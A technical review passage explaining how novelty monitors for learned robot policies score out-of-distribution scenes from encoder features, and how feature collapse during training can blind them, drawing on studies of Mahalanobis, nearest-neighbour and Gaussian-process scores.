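# Feature collapse and distance awareness in robot policy encoders

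## How a robot policy's features are used to detect novelty, and how they can fail

A robot policy is a program, now usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into movements. Engineers commonly train policies on recorded demonstrations, and such a policy can behave erratically in a scene unlike anything in the recordings. Researchers therefore often run a monitor alongside the policy, which scores how unfamiliar the current scene is and raises an alarm when the score gets too high. Many monitors compute this score from features, the intermediate numbers that the policy's network computes from a camera image to produce an action, rather than from the image itself.

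Feature collapse occurs when a policy's network gives an unfamiliar scene the same features as a familiar one, or nearly the same, so comparing them does not reveal that the scene is new. The opposite property is distance awareness, which means that the model's uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data. Both ideas come from work on image classification. Researchers disagree about how much a policy should give up to avoid collapse, and about whether it should always avoid it.

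### From camera image to action

Behaviour cloning is a common way to train a policy from demonstrations. People steer the robot through a task many times while a computer records each observation $o$ (camera images, joint positions, perhaps an instruction) and the action $a$ the person chose. Training then adjusts the policy network to reproduce those actions. The network's encoder $f$ turns an observation into a feature vector $z = f(o)$, and a later part $g$ computes the action from $z$, so the whole policy is $g(f(o))$.

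The demonstrations cover only the states that the demonstrators visited, and the robot tends to leave those states during execution. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that training measures errors on one distribution of observations, and the robot's own actions then change that distribution. If the gripper ends up a centimetre too far left, the robot's view is slightly unfamiliar, its next action is slightly worse, and the error can grow.

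Current policies follow the same general path, but with more stages. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) uses SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a policy built on a network pretrained on images and text. SmolVLA's vision-language backbone turns a workspace camera image, a wrist camera image, a written instruction and the robot's state into a sequence of vectors. A second network, the action expert, uses that sequence to refine random noise in ten steps into a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each.

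"The features" can mean the numbers at several points along this path. Keller and colleagues averaged the backbone's final vectors for each camera and for the instruction, then appended the robot's state, which gave 2,888 numbers. They also tried the action expert's last hidden state, averaged to 480 numbers. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) used the layer just before the final linear map to actions. The choice matters because averaging can lose information that the encoder kept.

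### Three novelty scores

A novelty score is meant to rise as an observation's features lie farther from the training features, or in sparser regions among them. An engineer first passes the demonstrations through the trained encoder once and stores the resulting features $z_1, \dots, z_N$. At run time, the monitor compares each new observation's features $z$ with the stored ones. It is intended to give high scores to out-of-distribution (OOD) observations, those unlike the training data.

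The Mahalanobis distance summarises the stored features by their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$s_M(z) = (z-\mu)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

The score measures how far $z$ is from the mean, scaled by the training features' spread in each direction. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score in a direction with variance 4, but 400 in a direction with variance 0.01 (ignoring $\lambda$, a small constant that keeps the matrix inverse stable). *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the score for image classifiers, with one mean per class and a shared covariance, and used the distance to the closest class. Robot demonstrations usually come without classes. Seligmann and colleagues fit a separate mean and covariance for each position in the action chunk and keep the largest distance. *Closing the Lab-to-Store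 Gap* (2026), on humanoid robots in shops, instead fits a mixture of several Gaussians, arguing that one task allows several valid configurations and a single Gaussian would flag legitimate ones.

A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the feature cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length one, sort the stored vectors by their distance from the new one, and read off the distance to the $k$-th:

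$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2 .$$

Their tests showed that a classifier's features do not follow a Gaussian within each class. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, 37.9% of OOD images also passed with the Mahalanobis score, and 29.2% with the nearest-neighbour score. This error rate is their version of FPR@95. Both kinds of distance have since been used in robotics, including as baselines in *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for VLAs.

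The remaining score comes from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian, so that observing it at some points narrows the range of plausible values nearby. A kernel $k(z,z')$ fixes how strongly the values at two points go together, and the Gaussian kernel $k(z,z') = \exp(-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2 / 2\ell^2)$ falls from one towards zero as the points move apart. Keller and colleagues use the variance that remains at $z$ after conditioning on all the stored features:

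$$u(z) = 1 - \mathbf{c}^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} \mathbf{c},$$

where the vector $\mathbf{c}$ lists the kernel values between $z$ and each stored feature, and the matrix $K$ holds those between all pairs of stored features. With a single stored feature and a tiny $\lambda$, the formula reduces to about $1 - k^2$. That is nearly 0 at the stored feature itself, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$, and above 0.999 at a distance of $3\ell$. The formula contains no actions, only positions in feature space, so it measures how well the demonstrations cover a region and nothing about what the policy does there.

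Researchers mostly compare scores by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen OOD input above a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. When Keller and colleagues moved another object next to the target in simulated household scenes, their two whole-policy scores reached 0.75 and 0.80. The same formula applied to the wrist camera's vectors alone, before the backbone mixed them with the other inputs, reached 0.93.

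### When an unfamiliar object leaves the features unchanged

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a two-armed robot to fold a red towel. In one test, they crumpled the towel and placed a blue spatula to its right, an object that appears in none of the demonstrations. Suppose the encoder $f$ had learned to output the same features with or without the spatula, though the paper does not report this. If $o$ is the ordinary scene and $o'$ is the same scene with the spatula added, then $f(o') = f(o)$, so $s(f(o')) = s(f(o))$ for every score $s$ that takes only features as input. Replacing a Mahalanobis distance with a Gaussian process would not help, because both use the same features.

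Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) named this feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* and defined it as the mapping of out-of-distribution (OOD) data to in-distribution features. They noted that collapse can help accuracy while hurting OOD detection. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) illustrated the effect in two dimensions in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a small network to separate two clusters of points and marked a point far from both with a star. The network mapped the plane onto a single line, where the star overlapped one of the classes. A Gaussian process on those features would assign the star high confidence.

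In a starker case from the same paper, this time with real images, a Gaussian-process classifier trained on CIFAR-10 got 93.6% of its test images right, but its AUROC for telling them from photographs of house numbers was 0.498, which is chance. With an encoder constrained to preserve distances, the AUROC was 0.959. The two encoders also differed in architecture, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement. A second method on the unconstrained architecture reached 0.876, which suggests that collapse comes in degrees. Complete collapse makes OOD detection from high-level features impossible, but *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) says this of collapse in general, which is too strong for a case like the 0.876. For partial collapse, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, look at how much the feature densities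 of familiar and OOD images overlap.

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) define a model as distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty can be written as $u(x) = v(d(x, \mathcal{X}))$, where $d$ is the average squared distance from the input $x$ to the training inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and $v$ is a monotonic function. The distance must measure something meaningful, such as similarity of content, rather than the number of differing pixels. They require the output stage to respond to distances between features, and the encoder to keep those distances consistent with the meaningful distances between inputs. The three scores above meet the first requirement, but feature collapse violates the second, and no output stage can repair that.

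Neural collapse is different from feature collapse. It occurs late in a classifier's training, when the *training* features of each class shrink towards their class mean and the means spread out at equal angles. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, measure it as the variance within classes divided by the total variance, without using any OOD inputs. Tight clusters could in principle help a monitor, since a stray input stands out against them, and Sun and colleagues found that compact features improved their nearest-neighbour score. Detection suffers when the network also maps novel inputs into the clusters. Jimenez and Katzfuss call the two phenomena closely related but distinct, and they use a low variance ratio as a convenient proxy for feature collapse.

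Loss of effective rank is different again. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, compute effective rank from the share $p_i$ of the total variance that lies along each principal direction of the training features:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

If ten directions carry equal variance and the rest carry none, the effective rank is 10. In one test, an ordinary classifier of satellite images produced 2,048 numbers per image with an effective rank of 8.1. With so few active directions, novel images have few ways to differ from familiar ones, but low rank does not prove feature collapse. In 38 of 40 training runs with the ordinary loss, OOD images still had more energy outside the dominant directions, on average, than familiar images.

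### What a conformal threshold can and cannot guarantee

Each score needs a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm, but engineers usually have no collection of failures to tune it on. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using only successful rollouts (complete runs of the policy). *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets aside successful rollouts, smooths the score over each one and records the highest smoothed value. The threshold is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of these values, where $\alpha$ is the chosen false-alarm rate.

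With 99 successful rollouts and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 maximum scores. The maximum score of a new successful rollout under the same conditions is equally likely to take any rank among the resulting 100, so it has a 5% chance of falling in the top five and setting off a false alarm. The argument does not depend on the shape of the score's distribution. Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary over the course of the task and bound the share of successful rollouts in which the score crosses it at any point.

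The guarantee depends on new rollouts resembling those used for calibration. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states it only for test runs from the same distribution, and the bimanual study lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changed surroundings among the factors that can invalidate it. When Xu and colleagues set thresholds using only familiar scenes in their real-robot experiments, most of their scores flagged most rollouts from unfamiliar starting conditions as failures, including successful ones.

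Collapse produces the reverse problem, and calibration does nothing about it. Suppose the encoder maps novel scenes onto familiar features so completely that the score has the same distribution on both. For any threshold $\tau$,

$$P(s > \tau \mid \text{novel}) = P(s > \tau \mid \text{familiar}) = \alpha .$$

A monitor calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 50 of 1,000 successful rollouts in ordinary towel scenes, and also about 50 of 1,000 rollouts with the spatula. Lowering the threshold until it flags 200 of the spatula rollouts makes it flag about 200 of the ordinary ones too, so its AUROC is 0.5. The conformal guarantee covers only the false-alarm rate, which matches its 5% target at the calibrated threshold. An engineer who checks the monitor only on familiar scenes therefore cannot discover the problem.

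### Unfamiliar inputs, informative features and failing policies

Whether an input is unfamiliar, whether the features reflect this, and whether the policy will fail are separate questions, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

In one test, Keller and colleagues shifted the robot's reported gripper position by 3 cm. A score on the raw state values detected the shift perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, while a score on the 2,888 backbone features did no better than chance, at 0.50. A chance-level score is a reason to suspect feature collapse, but it doesn't establish that the encoder lost the signal. Here, a score on the backbone's final state vector alone reached 0.69, so some of the signal had survived, and the averaging or compression inside the larger score may have hidden it.

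Novelty scores are an even weaker guide to whether the policy will fail. In the same experiments, mild image noise raised the wrist-camera score with no observed loss of success. Among the changes that one score detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others reduced it to zero. As Keller and colleagues write, "Unfamiliarity is not harm." *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this with a monitor that raises an alarm only when the features look novel and the policy's sampled actions also vary widely. Seligmann and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm on either signal, to avoid missing failures where the policy acts inconsistently in a scene that looks normal.

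*Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) finds that when public VLAs are moved to altered robot setups, the shift in wrist-camera features ranks the setups by their change in success for four policies, but misses physical failures. When used to detect whether success had dropped significantly, the shift beat always guessing the more common answer for only one policy, with 87% accuracy against 79%. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that monitors fitted to particular disturbances must also be tested on held-out ones, because only those tests can distinguish a monitor that predicts failure from one that only recognises the disturbance.

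There are four main approaches to feature collapse. Liu and colleagues and Mukhoti and colleagues constrain the network to preserve distances between inputs, chiefly through spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input. Yang and colleagues keep the architecture unchanged and add a training objective that keeps the features rich. A third approach is to accept some of the loss as useful invariance, since a policy that folds a towel equally well with or without a spatula beside it has little need to represent the spatula. Keller and colleagues score the trained policy's existing features without changing the policy.

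## Why training only for the task can erase signs of novelty

Gradient descent adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the error on the demonstrations. If no towel-folding demonstration contains a spatula, the encoder's response to a spatula does not affect that error, so training does not require the encoder to respond to it. Other influences on the weights determine whether the response persists, weakens or disappears. A novelty score can use a weakened response, but it needs some response to detect the spatula.

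### Inputs that the task loss ignores

The simplest encoder is a linear map, $z = Ax$. For one demonstration, the gradient of the task loss $L$ with respect to the weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x^\top .$$

Suppose every demonstration input $x$ is orthogonal to a direction $v$ in input space, so that $x^\top v = 0$. The gradient multiplied by $v$ is then zero, so training on the task loss leaves $Av$, the encoder's response to that direction, at its initial value.

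Weight decay, a common form of regularization, shrinks even responses that the loss does not affect, because it multiplies every weight by slightly less than one at each step. Yang and colleagues trained their main classifier with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, which gives a factor of 0.99995. At that rate, such a response takes about 46,000 steps to shrink to a tenth of its size. This estimate assumes a constant learning rate and a plain linear layer, so it is only a rough guide to real networks.

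Other information, like the flicker of a lamp, varies across the demonstrations without affecting the correct action. The task loss does act on this information, because any flicker that leaks into the predicted action adds error, so training weakens its effect on the output. The encoder could still carry the flicker and leave the later layers to ignore it, but weight decay penalizes the weights this requires. Yang and colleagues work through a linear case with a label $y = \pm 1$ and an input $x = y\,a + s$, where $s$ is a nuisance unrelated to the label. In this case, an optimal encoder $A$ exists that responds only to $a$, because responding to anything else adds to the regularization penalty without helping to predict $y$. If a novel input differs from a familiar one by some $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$, then $A\delta \approx 0$ and the encoder maps both inputs to nearly the same features,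 which is feature collapse.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that a network trained to classify inputs from a single domain inevitably loses information about the domain. It divides an input into features $x_y$ that determine the class and features $x_d$, independent of $x_y$, that mark the domain. If the network compresses its input as far as it can without losing the label, the mutual information $I(x_d; z)$ between the domain features and the network's representation $z$ is zero. Real networks may never compress that far. Mutual information also depends on which inputs are considered. A quantity that doesn't vary across them has zero mutual information with $z$, even if the encoder would respond strongly to a change in it. Zero mutual information on the training data therefore doesn't prove that the representation would stay the same in a new domain.

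### Shrinking and erasing

Suppose the demonstrations vary in two independent ways, $x_1$ with a standard deviation of 1 and $x_2$ with a standard deviation of 0.1, both centred on zero. A novel input at $(0, 1)$ is ten standard deviations from the mean along $x_2$, so its Mahalanobis distance (the square root of the score $s_M$ defined earlier) is 10. A typical demonstration has a distance of a little over 1.

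Now let training shrink the second coordinate, so that the encoder outputs $(x_1,\ 0.01\,x_2)$. The novel input's features are $(0,\ 0.01)$, but the training features' standard deviation along that axis has also shrunk, to 0.001. The distance is still

$$\frac{0.01}{0.001} = 10 .$$

Adding the stabilising constant $\lambda = 0.001$ to the variances changes the distance to

$$\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{0.001^2 + 0.001}} \approx 0.32 .$$

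The constant is a thousand times larger than the variance it was meant to stabilise, and about three quarters of ordinary demonstrations now score higher than the novel input. A nearest-neighbour score also detects the novel input poorly. With 100 stored demonstrations, neighbours near the centre already lie about 0.01 apart along $x_1$, so a further 0.01 along the other axis is hard to distinguish from ordinary spacing.

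If the encoder instead outputs only $x_1$, the novel input has the same features as a demonstration at $(0, 0)$. No choice of $\lambda$ and no other score on those features can separate them. An engineer would have to retrain the encoder or read an earlier layer to tell the two apart.

A smaller $\lambda$ can recover a shrunken signal, but only if the engineer has enough data to estimate the tiny variances reliably. Rounding can also erase the shrunken signal. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in large networks, neighbouring values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so a deviation of 0.01 in a feature that averages 1 is barely more than one step.

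### Domain-sensitivity collapse

Yang and colleagues apply this reasoning to image classifiers whose training images all come from one visual domain, such as a single satellite sensor. The domain distinguishes these images from most others but doesn't help predict their class. Yang and colleagues call the resulting loss of domain information "domain-sensitivity collapse".

Their analysis starts by splitting the covariance of the training features in two:

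$$\Sigma = \underbrace{\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top}_{\text{between classes}} + \underbrace{\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu_c)(z-\mu_c)^\top \mid c\big]}_{\text{within classes}},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of images in class $c$, $\mu_c$ is that class's mean and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The first term covers at most $C-1$ directions, because the weighted deviations of the class means from the overall mean add up to zero. The classification loss rewards separation between classes but not variety within them, so the second term tends to shrink. If it vanished, seven classes would leave variance in at most six directions, however many numbers the encoder outputs. Random changes to the colours of training images add to the pressure by teaching the network to ignore style.

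The theory then turns to novelty scores. Let $P$ project features onto the few directions with the most variance, and let $\tau^2$ bound the average squared length of what the projection leaves out. For the nearest-neighbour score $S$, the theorem states that

$$W_1\big(S(z_{\text{familiar}}),\, S(z_{\text{OOD}})\big) \le L_k\,\varepsilon + 4L_k\,\tau^2 .$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the scores in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. $\varepsilon$ measures how much familiar and OOD features differ within the dominant directions, and $L_k$ is at most 1. The proof first shows that ignoring the weak directions changes distances little. It then assumes that OOD features resemble familiar ones in the dominant directions, so the two sets of scores must be similar.

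The proof requires both OOD and familiar features to have little energy in the weak directions. Combined with a small $\varepsilon$, this is already close to assuming feature collapse. The last term in the formula also seems too small, because the lemma behind it concerns squared distances, while the score is a plain distance. If familiar features densely fill the dominant subspace and OOD features lie 0.1 above it, the two groups' scores differ by 0.1, but the formula gives a maximum difference of 0.04. Replacing $\tau^2$ with a term of order $\tau$, as in the first step of the proof, fixes this and keeps the general conclusion.

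A more important limit is that the theorem bounds the absolute gap between scores, while detection depends on the gap relative to the scores' spread. If all familiar scores lie between 0.010 and 0.012 and all OOD scores equal 0.020, the two groups differ by at most 0.01, yet they are perfectly separable, with an AUROC of 1.

For the regularized Mahalanobis score, Yang and colleagues show that the weak directions contribute at most

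$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\lVert (I-P)(z-\mu_c)\rVert^2 ,$$

which is of order $\tau^2/\lambda$. In the two-coordinate example this is $0.01^2/0.001 = 0.1$, the square of the distance of 0.32. With $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ the limit rises to 100 and no longer rules out detection. Yang and colleagues accept that some other scoring rule might recover the signal.

### Measurements on eight image datasets

Yang and colleagues tested the theory by training a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on each of eight single-domain datasets. As novel images, they used roughly a third of the classes, which they withheld from training, and images from other domains, including house numbers, textures and chest X-rays. The table gives the geometry of the training features and the Mahalanobis error on images from other domains. This error is their version of FPR@95, the share of familiar images flagged when the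 threshold catches 95% of OOD images.

| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Rank ÷ classes | Variance within classes | Familiar images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 0.86 | 0.9% | 12.7% |
| Fashion products | 7 | 6.2 | 0.88 | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 0.97 | 2.0% | 52.2% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 1.06 | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 1.13 | 65.1% | 30.2% |
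| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 1.15 | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Garbage | 6 | 79.0 | 13.17 | 77.2% | 14.5% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 61.58 | 89.5% | 46.5% |

On six datasets, the effective rank is close to the number of classes. The rocks and garbage datasets are exceptions, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to variety within their classes. Two photographs of the same kind of rock can look so different that the network cannot discard the variation without losing cues needed for classification. The yoga dataset is an intermediate case because most of its variance is within classes but lies along only a few directions.

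The table supports the prediction about rank better than the one about detection. The Mahalanobis score wrongly flagged only 3.7% of familiar images on the severely collapsed kidney dataset, but 46.5% on the rocks, where collapse was mildest. Across the eight datasets, the rank correlation between the fourth column and the error is about 0.43, so less collapse went with slightly more errors. This is weak evidence because there are only eight datasets and they differ in other ways. For example, the rock classifier had only 1,245 training images, too few to determine a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, and got about 67% of its test images right.

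The kidney results fit better with the idea that training shrinks signs of novelty than that it erases them. A score computed from the classifier's outputs wrongly flagged 79.2% of familiar images as novel, and the nearest-neighbour score wrongly flagged 31.5%. The Mahalanobis score, which amplifies low-variance directions, did far better than both. OOD images also usually had extra energy outside the dominant directions. Together, these findings suggest that some signal remained in the low-variance directions.

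Comparing one pretrained network before and after fine-tuning gives more direct evidence. DINOv2 is a vision network trained on a large, varied collection of unlabeled images. When Yang and colleagues used its features unchanged, the Mahalanobis score wrongly flagged 1.1% of familiar images on average. After they fine-tuned the network on each narrow dataset, the score wrongly flagged 22.3%. The effective rank fell during fine-tuning, and errors generally rose, but by very different amounts. The error rose from 7.2% to 59.8% on the rocks and from 0.7% to 37.3% on the food, but stayed below 0.4% on both tissue datasets. Fine-tuning on narrow data can therefore make a good detector much worse, but the ResNet's rank per class does not predict where this will happen. Adding a training objective that restored some of the lost variety also lowered the ResNet's average error.

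Withheld classes from the same domain were much harder to detect. The ResNet's Mahalanobis score wrongly flagged an average of 70.1% of familiar images as new, while a random score would flag 95%. Unchanged DINOv2 features did worse, at 81.2%, so losing general visual information during training cannot fully explain the difficulty. Telling a new kind of tissue from known kinds requires fine distinctions that neither network had learned to emphasize. For a robot, an unfamiliar object on the usual table may resemble this case more than a move to a different building does.

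### The log-determinant in deep kernel learning

A second mechanism arises when an engineer trains an encoder and a Gaussian process together, a method called deep kernel learning. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trace it to the training objective, the log marginal likelihood of the training targets $\mathbf{y}$:

$$\log p(\mathbf y) = -\tfrac12 \log\lvert sK+\sigma^2 I\rvert \;-\; \tfrac12\,\mathbf y^\top (sK+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf y + \text{constant}.$$

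The matrix $K$ holds the kernel values between the features of all $N$ training inputs, $s$ scales the kernel, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The second term measures how well the model fits the targets. Once $s$ is at its best value, this term always equals $-N/2$, so any further gain must come from the first term, the log-determinant.

With two training inputs and no noise, the determinant of $K$ is $1-k^2$, where $k$ is the kernel value between their features. As the features move together, $k$ approaches 1, so the determinant approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit. The objective subtracts this logarithm, so training can increase the likelihood by pulling features together. Observation noise and the network's limited flexibility keep the gain finite in practice.

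The informal proof omits that the best scale $s$ also depends on the features. If both inputs have the target 1, moving their features closer together, from $k=0$ to $k=0.9$, raises the log-likelihood by 1.47, even after $s$ adjusts. If the targets are 1 and $-1$, the same move lowers it by 1.47. In this small case, the objective rewards moving features closer together only when the inputs need the same output.

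The determinant involves only training inputs, so the argument explains why their features bunch together but does not prove that novel inputs land among them. Novel inputs land there only if the encoder also compresses the space around and between the training inputs. This happened in Van Amersfoort and colleagues' two-dimensional example, where the network flattened the plane onto a line. They also warn that reducing the features to 25 numbers before the Gaussian process, as an earlier method did, increases the risk of feature collapse.

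This mechanism affects only encoders trained through a Gaussian process. Keller and colleagues calculated their Gaussian-process variance on an already trained robot policy, so the log-determinant never influenced its features. Any collapse in those features must have come from the policy's own training.

### Whether neural collapse helps or hurts detection

Yang and colleagues treat neural collapse, the tight clustering of training features around class means, as the extreme form of their problem and call it "catastrophic for OOD detection". Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) report the opposite in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They trained classifiers on ImageNet-100, a varied set of photographs in 100 classes, and found that VGG17 layers with stronger collapse were better at detecting OOD images, with a correlation of 0.77.

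They then designed a network with an encoder that resists collapse, followed by two frozen layers that encourage it. On VGG17, the within-class spread (relative to the distance between classes) was 2.18 in the encoder and 0.39 after the frozen layers. The share of OOD images accepted as familiar fell from 87.6% to 65.1%. Replacing the frozen layers with trainable ones weakened collapse, raising the spread to 0.50 and the share of OOD images accepted to 74.0%. This share is also called FPR@95, but here the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, so the figures aren't comparable with those of Yang and colleagues.

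Other results in the same paper show that tighter clusters are not enough for good detection. With one frozen layer instead of two, the clusters were slightly tighter, at 0.375, but the error was 87.4%. On a small vision transformer, the full method cut the error from 90.2% to 83.2%, even though the clusters were slightly looser than in the ordinary network.

Both findings can be true, because tight clusters help a monitor only if novel inputs stay outside them. A network trained on 100 varied kinds of object needs many visual features to tell them apart, and some of those features will probably respond to a new object, whereas a network trained on five kinds of kidney tissue needs fewer features. Harun and colleagues scored the classifier's outputs rather than distances between features, so their experiments don't directly test the theory about distance scores.

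The two groups interpret the work of Jarrod Haas and his co-authors in opposite ways. Harun and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Haas as evidence that scaling features to length one during training strengthens collapse and improves detection. Yang and colleagues cite Haas's work as showing that collapse harms detection and that the same scaling partly repairs the harm. Haas, Yolland and Rabus say in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (2024) that the 2023 study left the connection unclear.

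Haas and colleagues explain their results by the length of feature vectors. Under ordinary classification training, neural collapse pushes all feature vectors towards the same length, so length is little help in judging an individual image. If the network scales features to length one just before its final layer during training, the loss no longer penalises differences in the original length. That length then tends to grow for images with familiar features, so a short vector signals novelty. Using length as the novelty score gave an AUROC of 0.974 against house numbers after 60 training epochs on CIFAR-10, and 0.887 against CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with different classes. Haas and colleagues say the method does not depend on neural collapse, so their results do not settle whether collapse is helpful. They do show that some monitors discard length even though it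 can carry a signal of novelty. The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues, for example, scales every vector to length one before measuring distances.

Detection also depends on the pretrained network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) applied the same score to twelve image networks. Under the protocol of the standard OpenOOD benchmark, FPR@95 averaged over five OOD datasets ranged from 25.3% to 45.7% across the networks. For one transformer architecture, pretraining on a larger image collection before the usual ImageNet training reduced FPR@95 from 45.7% to 35.7%. For another network, detection was best when the score used mainly low-variance directions, as the shrinking example would predict, but other networks relied on different parts of the spectrum.

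No single measure of collapse explained these differences. The best predictor Janiak and colleagues found was the number of directions in which features vary locally, multiplied by how steeply the within-class variances fall from one direction to the next. Effective rank alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether an encoder can support a novelty score.

### From classifiers to robot policies

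Most robot policies have no classes, so the split into between-class and within-class variance does not apply to them directly. The argument about missing gradients does. Suppose a policy computes its action from its last features $h$ as $\hat{\mathbf y} = Wh + b$, and training minimises half the squared error from the demonstrated action $\mathbf y$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W^\top (Wh + b - \mathbf y).$$

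This gradient is always a combination of the rows of $W$. If the action has seven numbers, the task loss can push the last features in at most seven directions, and weight decay tends to shrink the features' components in the other directions.

Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, observed feature collapse in networks trained to imitate experts. In one experiment, a network learned to predict speed and steering angle from 600,000 images of simulated driving, and its last-layer features settled close to a two-dimensional plane. In three simulated locomotion tasks, the features settled close to a subspace with one dimension for each number in the action. The collapse appeared only with weight decay, but a small amount was enough.

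Training can compress features further, into fewer dimensions than the actions themselves. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) estimated how many numbers are needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface that the features occupy. For a simulated running robot with six-number actions, the demonstrated actions had an estimated dimension of 5.3, but one collapsed network's features had only 3.6. Such networks made larger errors on test data, whereas neural collapse often accompanies good accuracy in classifiers. Engineers who choose policies by their test error may therefore avoid the most extreme cases. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and greater depth also produced collapse.

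Neither study tested novelty detection, so the implications for monitors are an inference. If the last features lie entirely within the span of the directions that $W$ reads, and those directions are independent, the predicted action determines the features exactly. A novelty score computed from these features can then detect an unusual action, but not an unusual scene that leads to a usual action, such as a spatula beside a towel that the robot folds in the normal way. An OOD input could still move the features outside that subspace, and a score that gives weight to low-variance directions might detect it. The scores that Seligmann and colleagues compute just before the final linear map are the most exposed to this problem. Earlier layers are less directly exposed because they must retain the information that later layers use to compute the action.

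The single-domain argument also seems likely to apply when the demonstrations come from only a few scenes. The table, the lighting and the camera position may hardly change, so training would do little to preserve the encoder's response to them. The policy does need object positions to do its task, because the correct movement depends on them. A policy trained in one kitchen might therefore register a displaced cup but not a new tabletop.

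Many current policies start from networks pretrained on far more varied images than any set of demonstrations contains. Those networks respond to many things that the demonstrations lack, but fine-tuning can weaken these responses, as it did with DINOv2. How much of the response survives probably depends on how long fine-tuning lasts, which layers it changes and how strong the weight decay is. An engineer can check by computing the same novelty score from the encoder's features before and after fine-tuning, on scenes that differ from the demonstrations in known ways.

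## The case for networks that preserve distances

The main argument for building distance awareness into the network is that the constraint applies to every input, including scenes that nobody has photographed. An engineer who compares an encoder's features before and after fine-tuning learns only about the changes they thought to test. The constraint also requires no examples of novel scenes, and it acts before signs of novelty disappear from the features.

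### Two conditions for distance awareness

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, treat uncertainty as a game against nature. A classifier chooses its predicted probabilities, and nature then chooses the true ones, with complete freedom for inputs outside the training domain. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that an input $x$ is familiar and there are $K$ classes, the prediction with the smallest worst-case error is

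$$p(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\,p_{\text{learned}}(y \mid x) + \big(1-\pi(x)\big)\,\frac{1}{K}.$$

The classifier should rely on what it learned to the extent that the input is familiar, and otherwise spread its probability evenly across the classes. A robot has no direct equivalent of this even spread, since a random action is not a cautious one, but it could stop or call for help instead. The formula contains the probability that the input is familiar, and Liu and colleagues argue informally that a model needs some notion of distance from the training data to estimate it.

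Their requirement that the encoder $f$ preserve meaningful distances $d$ between inputs, introduced earlier, becomes a pair of limits:

$$L_1\, d(x,x') \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x,x'), \qquad 0 < L_1 < L_2 .$$

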